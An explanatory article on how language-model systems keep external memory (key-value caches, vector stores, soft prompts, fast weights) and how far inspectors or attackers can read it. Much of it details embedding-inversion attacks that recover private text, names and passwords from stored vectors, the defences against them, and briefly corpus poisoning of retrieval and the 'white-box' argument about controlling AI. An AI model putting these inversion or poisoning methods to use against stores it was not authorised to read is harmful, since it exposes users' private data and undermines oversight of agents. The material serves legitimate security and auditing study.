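# Neural external memory in language-model systems and how far it can be read

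## What external memory is and what it means to read it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training produces its weights, a file of numbers that normally stays the same from one conversation to the next. Most products that use such a model also need material from after training, such as what a user said last week, which files a program has already opened, or the text of a new manual. The system keeps that material outside the weights and feeds it to the model later. An external store is any state that a system keeps this way, and the reader model is the language model that takes that state as input and acts on it.

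Many external stores hold plain text, which anyone with permission can read. Others hold only numbers, which may be vectors that represent sentences, intermediate results copied out of the model, or the weights of small networks that change while the system runs. Whether people can read these numbers depends on the kind of store and on what "read" means.

### Weights, tokens, activations and attention

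Training works by gradient descent. A computer measures how wrong the model's predictions are, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats this many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion weights.

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model operates on these rather than on letters. OpenAI's help pages give about four characters per token as a rough estimate for English. For example, an agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email) might save this note for its own later use: "The client moved the launch to Thursday. Do not email the press list until Maria approves the text." The note has 99 characters and takes up 99 bytes as text, or 20 tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one.

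Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which each layer then changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they are computed for each input, whereas the model's weights stay the same. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on such internal vectors, contrasts them with text, which is legible at every step, while a single position in a vector has no straightforward match with anything a person would name.

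Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer multiplies a token's vector x by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values:

output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here K and V are the stacked keys and values, and d is the length of one key. Suppose the agent later processes the question "Shall I send the announcement now?" The query at "send" may score highly against the keys at "Do not email", and the values from those positions then contribute to the vector for "send".

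Old keys and values do not change when a new token arrives, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the cache size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model, and each head holds 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The note takes 2.5 MiB, about 26,000 times the size of its text.

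Despite its size, the 2.5 MiB cache holds no more information about the client or Maria than the sentences do, because anyone who has the weights and the 99 characters can compute the whole cache again. The cache stores that information in the form that attention uses.

### How a system writes state and reads it back

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides agent memory into three operations. Formation turns raw events into candidates for storage. For example, an agent might read a thread of eleven emails and keep two sentences. Evolution integrates the candidate with what is already stored, for instance by discarding an older note with an outdated launch date. Retrieval builds a query from the current situation and returns whatever seems relevant as additional input to the agent's next action. A system may run retrieval at every step or only at the start of a task.

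A key-value cache is a borderline case under this definition. While a conversation runs, the cache is state outside the weights, but nothing in it can be looked up separately from the model's own computation. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes caches as implicit memory and reserves "explicit" for storage with its own means of reading and writing. A cache comes closer to explicit memory when engineers save it to disk under an identifier and load it later. *LMCache* (2025) describes software for this, which moves caches out of the graphics processor's memory so that later queries can reuse them. Its users' caches had outgrown that memory.

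### The kinds of store

The simplest store is a text file or a database row. The agent saves the two sentences there, and the system later pastes them into the reader model's input.

A vector store adds a search index. An encoder, usually a separate network, turns each note into a dense embedding, a list of numbers whose length does not depend on the length of the text. One of the models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide produces 1,536 numbers by default, which take up 6 KiB at 4 bytes each. To search, the system embeds the query and returns the items whose vectors point in the most similar direction. In the usual design, the reader model receives only the retrieved text, not the embeddings.

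A saved key-value cache lets the reader model continue as if it had just processed the note. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes saving every session of a personal assistant this way and keeping the raw text beside it as the authoritative copy. The paper presents a design with calculated sizes but no measurements yet.

A trained cache has the same format, but gradient descent sets its numbers directly so that the model answers as though a certain document were in its context. The designer chooses the number of positions, each of which takes up 128 KiB in Llama-3.1-8B. There may be no text that would produce the numbers in a trained cache, so the earlier point about recomputation does not apply.

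Soft prompts are vectors that enter the model where token vectors normally do. A developer tunes a few of them for a task, such as handling press contacts cautiously, and they need not correspond to any words. Each vector holds 4,096 two-byte values, or 8 KiB.

A compression token goes in at the same point and has the same size, but a model that has learned to compress text produces it from the note in an ordinary run, with no tuning for each new item. One such token in place of the note's 20 takes 8 KiB, which is 1/320 the size of the cache and 83 times the size of the text.

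Some agents have latent memory modules, which store a pool of internal vectors and use learned rules to write and retrieve them. Hu and colleagues list latent memory as one of three forms of memory, alongside text and parameters. A module that stored the note as a single vector of 4,096 numbers would again use 8 KiB, though designs vary widely.

Fast weights are the parameters of a small network that the system updates while it processes input. Zhoubian and colleagues give Titans and end-to-end test-time training as examples. Processing the note changes parameters that already carry traces of everything else the system has processed, so the note takes up no space of its own.

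| Store | What the note becomes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 99 characters | 99 bytes |
| Vector store | one embedding of 1,536 numbers | 6 KiB |
| Computed key-value cache | keys and values for 20 tokens at 32 layers | 2.5 MiB |
| Trained cache | as many positions as the designer picks | 128 KiB per position |
| Soft prompt | a few tuned input vectors | 8 KiB per vector |
| Compression token | one learned input vector | 8 KiB |
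| Latent memory | one or more internal vectors | 8 KiB per vector of 4,096 numbers |
| Fast weights | small changes to a shared network | no separate size |

### Four tests of readability

The test most people have in mind is text recovery, which measures whether someone can turn the stored content back into words. A high score can be misleading, because a reconstruction of the note that loses only the word "not" gets 19 of 20 tokens right but removes the prohibition.

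Effect prediction is an inspector's ability to tell what the stored state will make the reader model do. An inspector can read every word of the plain-text note and still be unable to predict its effect. The wording does not settle whether the agent will hold back if a message from an unknown address, signed "Maria", approves the text, or whether it will count a newsletter as emailing the press list. If the note is in a vector store, the inspector must also predict whether the search will return it. An inspector can also predict effects without recovering any text. For example, they can load a saved cache without being able to decode any of its numbers, give the reader model a hundred variants of the request, and find that it declines every time. This supports a decent prediction, at least for requests like the ones in the trial.

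Provenance is the ability to trace an item to the event or text that wrote it. A clearly written note in a shared file still lacks provenance if it has no date or author, because nobody can tell whether the client wrote it or a stranger planted it. Kfir and Kfir's design supports this tracing well by giving each record a session identifier, timestamps, and digests, which are short fingerprints that reveal tampering. An auditor could use these to trace a record without understanding the cache itself.

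Editability is the ability to correct or delete an item with a predictable result. If the launch moves from Thursday to Friday, an editor can correct the text file by changing one word. Replacing the keys and values at "Thursday" in the cache is not enough, because from the second layer upward the model computed the keys and values of every later token with "Thursday" in context. Kfir and Kfir therefore warn that removing part of a session may require rebuilding its cache from the corrected text. An operator can easily delete a whole cache or a whole embedding, but fast weights have no row to delete.

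### Access, understanding and encryption

People who call a numeric store "unreadable" may mean that the numbers can't be accessed, can't be understood, or are encrypted. Access means being able to copy the numbers and, in the stronger form, change them. Understanding means being able to state what the numbers hold or do. Encryption deliberately scrambles data and is meant to make access useless without the key that reverses it.

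Either condition can occur without the other. An encrypted copy of the note is meaningless to a thief but clear to whoever has the key. The compression token has no key. Its file may sit unprotected on a disk, and its owner may have no more idea than the thief what the 4,096 numbers encode. Both conditions can also occur in one product, as when a provider returns an encrypted summary of a long conversation.

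Treating an embedding as encrypted data is a security risk, even though it looks scrambled. Anyone who can use the same encoder can test guesses about the original text. For example, they can embed a note once with "Thursday" and once with "Friday", and see which result matches the stored vector. Good encryption prevents an attacker from improving a guess step by step in this way, but embeddings were developed for search and not designed to prevent it.

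A participant in the online discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* compared an unstudied model to a homomorphically encrypted computation without the key. Such a computation runs on scrambled data without ever unscrambling it. The comparison fairly describes how little an onlooker learns by default, but it misleads about how much researchers could learn. The same participant grants that gradient descent can reach every computation in the model, and researchers can run experiments on each part and see what changes. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades conventional wisdom held models to be inscrutable. He credits recent research in interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what a network's numbers do, with showing otherwise.

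### The white-box argument

The difference between access and understanding also matters for a well-known argument for optimism about AI risk. Nora Belrose made it in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and Belrose and Quintin Pope built a longer case on it later that year in "AI is easy to control". Parents and teachers shape a brain that they can barely observe, since scanners pick up only coarse signals and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons. Developers of a neural network have "full read-write access" to every number in it, and can compute exactly how to change each weight to improve behaviour by whatever measure they choose. On this view, gradient descent is also very hard to deceive, because everything the network computes enters into the calculation. A secret plan to do harm would use parts of the network without improving its scores, so training would tend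 to remove it. The argument does not require anyone to understand the weights, so critics who reply that understanding lags far behind access have answered only part of it.

When part of what determines a system's behaviour lies in an external store, that part mostly remains accessible. An operator can copy the store, wipe it or roll it back, and some kinds, such as soft prompts and trained caches, are written by gradient descent. A plain-text store is easier to inspect than the weights, since people can read it as well as change it. However, a customer or a separate database company may hold the store, and the developer who trained the weights may never see it.

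The claim about gradient descent is weaker, because training acts only on the computations that occur during training. The note about Maria came from an email that arrived months later and that no developer chose, so training never acted on how the model uses that note. If a harmful instruction enters the store the same way, the original argument gives no reason to think that training will have removed it. A defender can reply that training shapes how a model treats notes in general, and that developers can let stores fill up during testing and watch the results. Both replies have merit, but they assume that good conduct will carry over from the tested cases to new ones, and much of the white-box argument's appeal was that it seemed to assume less.

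Pope and Belrose also saw an advantage in being able to reset an AI's memories and repeat an experiment exactly. With an external store, researchers can do this only if someone saved a snapshot at the right moment. Snapshots of numeric memory are large. At 30,000 tokens a day, the figure Kfir and Kfir use for planning, a year of one person's conversations takes up 1.44 terabytes as Llama-3.1-8B cache, compared with about 49 megabytes as text. Stores also differ from user to user and change daily, whereas a finding about the weights applies to every customer because they all share one set. A method that takes a researcher a week per store would therefore be of little use, even if it worked well on weights.

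## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. A researcher can train an inversion program once for a given encoder and then run it on any customer's vector store that the encoder filled. The program often recovers the exact wording of a text of one or two sentences, but for a full paragraph it usually recovers the topic and about half the words.

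### How a vector store finds a text

A vector store keeps each note's embedding under an identifier and ranks the notes by how closely their embeddings match the query's. The same encoder, written φ, produces both. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search returns the k items that score highest, with k often between three and ten. Suppose an agent has stored the note about the press list and Maria's approval, and searches for "May I write to journalists yet?" The two texts share almost no words, but a good encoder still gives them similar vectors because it has been trained to place texts with related meanings close together. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with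 older keyword search, which fails when the query and the document use different words for the same thing.

Many companies rent the search from a specialist provider. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the company sends the provider only vectors. The provider returns the identifier of the best match, and the company looks up the text on its own machine. The provider never receives the note's text, but this protects the client's plans only if nobody can recover the text from its vector.

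### Why embeddings seemed to hide their text

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reports that people often consider vectors safe to expose only because a list of 1,536 numbers means nothing to a human reader. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a more considered argument, that an encoder keeps the meaning of a text and discards its wording.

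There were also technical reasons to doubt that text could be recovered from embeddings. A neural network generally has no exact inverse, and a customer who calls an encoder over the internet cannot see its weights or gradients. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier attempts at inversion had produced little more than an unordered set of likely words.

The size of an embedding, however, was no reason to assume that its text could not be recovered. The embedding of the note about Maria has about 62 times the capacity needed to store the note's sentences. Whether it preserves their wording depends on how the encoder uses that capacity.

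### How Vec2Text works

Morris and colleagues treat inversion as a search. Given a stored vector e, they look for the text whose own embedding comes closest to it:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. The Vec2Text method instead uses two small language models, of about 235 million parameters each, to find good candidates quickly. The researchers trained both models on texts whose embeddings they had obtained themselves. The main experiment used five million Wikipedia passages, cut off at 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, a freely available encoder that produces 768 numbers per text.

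1. The first model receives the stored vector e and writes an initial guess.
2. The researcher sends the guess to the encoder, which returns its embedding, ê.
3. Subtraction gives the difference vector, e − ê. It records how far, and in which direction, the guess's embedding has to move to reach the target.
4. The second model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a new text.
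5. The researcher embeds the new text, keeps it if it is closer to e than the old one, and returns to the third step.

The search ends when the similarity reaches 1, when it stops rising, or when the search reaches the researcher's limit. Morris and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds. They treated a similarity of exactly 1 as proof that the text was correct, because they found no evidence that different texts share an embedding often enough to matter.

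This example uses invented texts and numbers, and its vectors have three numbers instead of 768. The stored text is "Do not email the press list until Maria approves", and its embedding is (0.60, 0.64, 0.48).

| Step | Text | Its embedding | Difference from the target | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | Email the press list once Marie approves | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | (−0.20, 0.04, 0.48) | 0.86 |
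| Correction 1 | Do not email the press list until Marie approves | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | (0.12, 0.00, −0.12) | 0.99 |
| Correction 2 | Do not email the press list until Maria approves | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |

The first guess has the right topic but omits the explicit prohibition. Its difference vector is large in the third position, which the corrector in this toy case has learned to associate with a missing "do not". In a real embedding, the pattern would spread over hundreds of numbers. The first correction restores the prohibition but leaves the wrong name, which the second correction fixes.

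A real run from the 2023 paper went much the same way. The target was a one-line biography of the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess scored 0.85 and got his birth date wrong by twenty years. The second scored 0.99 but still had the wrong day and the wrong town, so an inspector who stopped there could have accepted a false date. The third had the facts right, and the fourth restored a missing comma.

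Most of the accuracy comes from embedding each new guess. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without that feedback, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the corrector that had it. The first guess matters far less, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when starting from the first model's guess.

The researchers got their best results with a beam search, which follows several candidates at once. With a beam of eight, each round produces up to 64 new texts and keeps the eight closest to the target, so fifty rounds take at most 3,200 queries to the encoder. Morris and colleagues give a 2023 price of $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens for OpenAI's encoder. At that price, the queries to invert one 32-token text would cost about a cent, not counting the cost of training the models.

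### The 2023 results and the 2025 reproduction

Vec2Text recovered 92% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly with beam search, but none with a single first guess. On OpenAI's commercial encoder text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens. It recovered only 8.0% of passages of about 81 tokens, although most of the individual words were still right.

The paper also tested Vec2Text on clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. It did worst on specific medical details, such as when staff stopped ventilating a patient. Embeddings can therefore seriously leak identities even when the rate of exact recovery is low, and an inspector may be unable to recover the clinical facts from the same note.

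Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the experiments with the published models and got 94% on the Wikipedia passages. Their results on unfamiliar kinds of text were often lower than the original ones. They suspect the first team used other versions of the models. They also found that some of the original test samples held as few as 90 texts.

They also found that each inversion model works best at the length it was trained on. The model for passages of up to 128 tokens matched the original result at 81 tokens, but on 32-token passages it recovered only 4.8%. The first team's 60.9% came from a separate model that it never released. Someone inspecting a store of notes of different lengths may therefore need several models for the same encoder.

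Passwords are a direct test of the idea that encoders keep meaning and drop wording, since a password has hardly any meaning to keep. Seputis and Langerak tested 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three levels of strength. From ada-002 vectors, they recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, using a model that had not been trained on passwords. The model for GTR-base recovered none. The reason is unclear but may be that this model was trained on a smaller set of texts, so the failure is weak evidence that passwords can't be recovered from GTR-base vectors.

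### Newer commercial encoders

In November 2026 Elaasar and Lopes published a test of two commercial encoders released after ada-002, which dates from 2022. These were OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base included for comparison. They trained new Vec2Text models for each encoder on web passages and tested them on 800 samples in each of five categories. Every sample had 60 to 80 characters, about one sentence. The table shows the share of samples the models recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

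| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These rates are well below 92%, but the search was much smaller, with at most five corrections and no beam search. In the 2023 experiments, beam search alone raised exact recovery on GTR-base from 40.6% to 92.0%. The new figures are therefore weak evidence of how much text an attacker could recover with a larger search.

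Some of the health result may come from guesswork. The samples were questions put to chatbots, and many follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete from its training alone. Elaasar and Lopes ran no baseline without the embedding, so the share due to guesswork is unknown. Guesswork is unlikely to explain the whole figure, though, because the same texts gave 14.8% with one encoder and 47.4% with another. That gap must come from the vectors or from chance variation in training, and the study cannot separate the two because it had only one training run per encoder.

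The inversion models recovered code less well than any other kind of text, with all three encoders. A reconstruction with one wrong bracket counts as a failure, and the models had been trained on ordinary web prose, so the poor recovery does not establish that embeddings of code are private.

### Inversion with less access

Vec2Text requires access to the encoder that produced the vector, which it queries at every round, and millions of texts paired with their vectors to train its two models. Anyone who can query the encoder can also make the pairs. Most later methods drop one or both requirements but are less accurate.

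Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, presents a method that recovers text without querying the encoder after training. The model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over eight passes, guided by the stored vector. On 32-token texts, Xiao reports that 81.3% of tokens were correct. On average, about six tokens in each text were wrong, and any of them could be a name or a "not".

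*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who cannot query the encoder but has a leaked set of texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a substitute encoder on the leaked data and uses it to develop the attack. On texts from outside the leaked collection, the attack scored only about 10 to 18 on ROUGE-L, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

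ALGEN needs far fewer pairs. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a text generator on the vectors of their own encoder, using 150,000 public texts, which requires nothing from the target. They then use the leaked pairs to fit a matrix W that carries the target's vectors E_V into their own space, E_A, with the smallest squared error:

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹E_VᵀE_A

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, depending on the encoder, while Vec2Text trained on the same pairs scored below 18. ALGEN's generator reaches only 54 even on vectors from its own encoder, so more of the error comes from the generator than from the matrix.

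Chen and colleagues also stress that a single leaked pair yields a score of 10. Random vectors scored 7 in the same experiment. The algebra suggests that the single-pair result shows almost no recovery of individual texts, because a matrix fitted to one pair turns every stored vector into a scaled copy of the same vector. The generator therefore receives the same direction whatever the text was about. With 30 pairs the score passes 20, and from there on the method seems to preserve information about individual texts.

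ZSinvert and Zero2Text need no leaked text-vector pairs and no prior training, only the stored vector and permission to query the encoder. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, ZSinvert has a general language model write a rough candidate, then paraphrase and correct it, keeping at each stage the wording whose embedding is closest to the stored vector. It tends to recover the main content better than the exact words. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) present their method as a way to make such searches less demanding. Each query yields a text-vector pair, which the method uses to update a linear map between the attacker's own encoder and the target encoder. With this map, it can score most candidates locally.

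The last obstacle is an encoder that nobody outside can query or even name. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that an attacker can translate vectors from such an encoder into the space of a familiar one, without a single matching pair. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator under several demands at once:

- Translated vectors should be statistically indistinguishable from real vectors of the familiar encoder.
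- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Two vectors that were close before translation should be close afterwards.

This works only because different encoders arrange texts in roughly the same pattern. Jha and colleagues take this similarity as support for the conjecture that large networks converge on a shared representation.

The translated vector was nearer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, across 20 ordered pairs of encoders tested on Wikipedia-based text. Results on clinical records varied far more, and one pair scored only 1%. The pair that scored 100% on them, GTE and Stella, had such similar spaces that it also scored 100% on the Wikipedia text without translation. After translation the attacker can run ZSinvert, but Jha and colleagues claim only that this reveals sensitive information such as the topic of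 an email, not that it recovers the wording.

The translator also needs many vectors. The main experiments used a million from each encoder, each representing a 64-token passage. One person's assistant would take almost six years to store that many at 30,000 tokens a day, the rate Kfir and Kfir use for planning, but a company's document store could reach that size quickly. *mini-vec2vec (2025)* pursues the same alignment with linear transformations instead of vec2vec's neural networks.

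| Method | Queries to the encoder | Texts paired with vectors | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | at every round | millions, for training | nothing further |
| Masked diffusion | none after training | a training set from the same encoder | nothing further |
| Transferable attack | none | about 8,000 | a substitute encoder |
| ALGEN | none once the pairs exist | up to 1,000 | another encoder and a text generator |
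| ZSinvert | throughout | none | a general language model |
| Zero2Text | throughout | none | a language model and another encoder |
| vec2vec, then ZSinvert | none to the unknown encoder | none | a large pile of stored vectors and a familiar encoder |

Hiding the name of a public encoder gives little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identify it without seeing any vectors. They send questions to a search system that covers public documents, run the same questions through each candidate encoder, and rule out every candidate that returns a different set of documents.

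All this work is done from an attacker's position. An auditor who has the operator's cooperation usually has the encoder, and often the original texts too, because the system needs to pass them to the reader model. Such an auditor can embed each text again and check that the result matches the stored vector. This is quicker than inversion and reveals a vector that does not belong to the text stored with it. Inversion is useful when the texts are missing or the auditor has reason to distrust them.

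### Pages stored as many vectors

Some newer systems store many vectors for each document. They treat a page as an image, divide it into small squares and store one vector per square, so that a query can match a single table cell or caption. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, October 2026) showed how much of a page can be recovered from such an index. The encoder they attacked stores about 1,240 vectors per page, each with 320 numbers.

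They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from its vectors, then ran text-recognition software on the redrawn page. On 2,000 new pages, the redrawn versions contained 47.4% of the original words. Part of that is vocabulary that similar documents share, since using the most similar training page instead gave 23.4%. For numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which are harder to guess, the figures were 45.0% and 14.6%. When the team used a redrawn page as a search query, the original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time.

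In one redrawn statistical table, 59 of the 60 numeric cells were correct, though Liu and colleagues picked that page to make the point. The other cell shows −53 instead of 58. A reader could not spot the error, because the generator draws wrong numbers as sharply as right ones. Liu and colleagues found that two redrawings of the same page mostly agree where the text is genuine, so comparing several might separate recovered content from invention. They have not tested this as a filter.

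The same attack worked less well on a second encoder. It recovered 7.9% of the words, less than the 22.3% recovered by using the most similar training page instead, although the redrawn page could still be matched to its original in 70.2% of cases. Training data does not explain the difference, since a model for the first encoder, trained on the same collections, recovered 55.5% of the words.

Even so, the first encoder shows that long documents lose detail partly because they are squeezed into a single vector. A full page stored as one vector for every small area can keep its figures and layout. Saved key-value caches also hold separate vectors for each position.

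### Noise, rounding and other defences

An operator who wants to prevent inversion but keep search working can add random noise to each number in the vectors. Morris and colleagues tested this with a setting, λ, that controls the strength of the noise. They measured reconstruction quality with BLEU, which scores the word sequences shared with the original text from 0 to 100. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while the BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search almost completely failed, and its quality score on a collection of Quora questions dropped from 0.879 to 0.003.

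The range of useful λ values is narrow because the noise accumulates across all the numbers in the vector. For a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, λ = 0.01 adds a random vector of length 0.28, while λ = 0.1 adds one of length 2.8, which overwhelms the original. Seputis and Langerak confirmed that 0.01 works best and warned that operators must tune λ carefully.

They preferred quantisation, which rounds each number to one of 256 levels and so needs no tuning. On a collection of debating arguments, rounding cut the BLEU score from 59.1 to 19.0 and left search quality unchanged at 0.281. On the Quora questions, the BLEU score fell less, from 35.9 to 27.3.

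Neither result shows that the information is gone. In both cases, the researchers gave altered vectors to inversion models that had been trained on clean ones. After rounding, a 768-number vector still takes up 768 bytes, about six times the size of a 32-token text. Seputis and Langerak acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train an inversion model on rounded vectors.

ALGEN's results give further reason to doubt that noise protects stored embeddings. With ada-002 vectors, noise at λ = 0.01 lowered its reconstruction score only from 38.2 to 35.6, because a rough reconstruction does not depend on the fine detail that noise destroys. Noise at λ = 0.05 lowered the score to 20.6, but it also reduced the accuracy of a classifier using the same vectors from 74.5% to 49.5%.

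Chen and colleagues' results suggest that local differential privacy works against ALGEN, although they conclude that no defence they tried is effective. This defence adds noise according to a formula that limits how much the output can reveal about any input. Under it, ALGEN scored between 11 and 13, about the same as random vectors, which score 12. They count this as a remaining risk because it exceeds a quarter of the undefended score, but random vectors reach the same level, so the score is not evidence that ALGEN recovered any text. At the defence's weakest setting, classifiers kept almost all their accuracy, which is promising for classification. Whether the defence suits vector stores is still unknown, because Chen and colleagues did not measure search quality under it.

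Feng and colleagues have a language model write several questions that the document could answer, and they store the vectors of those questions instead of the document's own. For the note about Maria, one question might be "Who has to approve the press text?" Inversion then returns a question, which reveals only part of the document's content. Vec2Text's output still shared about 27% of its words with the document on average, and about 34% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

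For multi-vector pages, Liu and colleagues found that merging the vectors into a third as many cut word recovery to 7.6% and kept 99% of search quality. A merged vector can combine squares from different parts of the page. The team did not try to recover positions for the merged vectors, so a better attack may exist. Storing the vectors in random order seemed to work equally well until the team trained a model to restore the order, after which 93.5% of the redrawn pages could be matched to their originals.

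A defence that works against a thief works equally well against an auditor who has only the vectors.

### Long texts and what a search will return

Text length limits recovery more than any of these defences do. The table gives the original and reproduced BLEU scores for Vec2Text on ada-002 embeddings of five collections.

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
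| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| News-related tweets (Signal1M) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Wikipedia answers (Natural Questions) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The collections differ in subject as well as length, but the trend is clear. The 2023 reconstructions of the news articles had a word-overlap score of about 52 out of 100, with the words mostly out of sequence. That is enough to tell what an article is about, but not who did what to whom or whether an instruction said "always" or "never".

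Morris and colleagues tested only texts of up to 128 tokens, though encoders accept thousands and people routinely embed long passages. They also found that more searching kept improving the results, so their figures are not an upper limit on what can be recovered. Where inversion yields only the gist, sparse autoencoders can instead split a vector into a few directions that people then try to name.

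Even a perfect reconstruction of a stored text does not show when the system will use it. An inspector might recover the note about Maria word for word, but the note reaches the reader model only if it ranks among the top k results for some query, which depends on everything else in the store. If the agent later saves five newsletters about press lists and the search returns five items, the note may never appear again, even though its vector has not changed.

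Search results also depend on the rest of the system. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a comparison in which encoders with similar vectors still returned largely different documents when the search was limited to ten results. Many systems add a second model that reorders the results, or a threshold below which they return nothing. Attackers can also exploit the ranking. Seputis and Langerak mention work that applies Vec2Text to corpus poisoning, in which someone plants a text so that searches will return it, though the text need not look important when read on its own.

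An inspector who has the encoder and the whole store can run the search for any given query and see exactly what it returns, without inverting any embeddings. But they don't know which queries the agent will make in the future. A log of past queries is the best available substitute, and it is probably more useful for predicting the store's effects than a perfect inversion of every vector in it.

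## Explaining embedding spaces and retrieval encoders

Replaying a query shows an inspector which notes a vector store returns, but not why those notes ranked highest or what a slightly different query would return. Both depend on the encoder, whose training determines which texts get similar vectors. Researchers have explained some matches by splitting vectors into features that people can name, and others by experimenting on the encoder's internal parts. The features in published examples mostly correspond to topics, so they may not distinguish two notes that give opposite instructions on the same topic.

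### Training by contrast

Developers train a search encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and contrast each pair with texts that do not match. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives the usual loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, c⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, c⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here q is the query, c⁺ is its match and each c⁻ is a non-match. The score s is the dot product of two vectors, which equals their cosine similarity when both have length 1. The temperature τ is a small number that sets how much high-scoring non-matches affect the loss. The loss is near zero when the match scores far above every non-match. Otherwise, gradient descent changes the encoder's weights to pull the matching pair together and push the non-matches away from the query.

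The pairs can come from people or from the texts themselves. MS MARCO, a widely used collection of search queries, includes labels showing which passages are relevant to each query. Contriever is trained without labels, using pieces of the same document as matches and pieces of other documents in the training batch as non-matches. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that Contriever trained this way failed to prefer passages that contained the answer to a query over passages that only mentioned its subject. Encoders trained on MS MARCO did better.

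### Opposite notes with nearly equal scores

In this invented example, each vector has three numbers, and an agent's store holds three notes. The agent searches for "May I email the press list?", which has the vector (0.80, 0.60, 0.02).

| Note | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do not email the press list until Maria approves | (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) | 0.983 |
| Maria has approved, so email the press list | (0.70, 0.70, −0.14) | 0.977 |
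| The printer needs toner | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.187 |

The first score is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.14. The first two products give both press notes 0.98, and the third adds about 0.003 to one note's score and subtracts it from the other's. If the query's third number were −0.02, the permission would rank first. An agent that reads only the top note could therefore see the ban or the permission depending on a trivial change in the query's wording.

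Training does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the query and the ban form a training pair, and the printer note is the only non-match. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is about 0.0000001, so this example barely changes the encoder. Adding the permission as a non-match raises the loss to 0.64, and gradient descent then pushes the two notes apart much more strongly. Whether an encoder distinguishes a rule from its opposite depends heavily on whether its developers included such contrasts in the training data.

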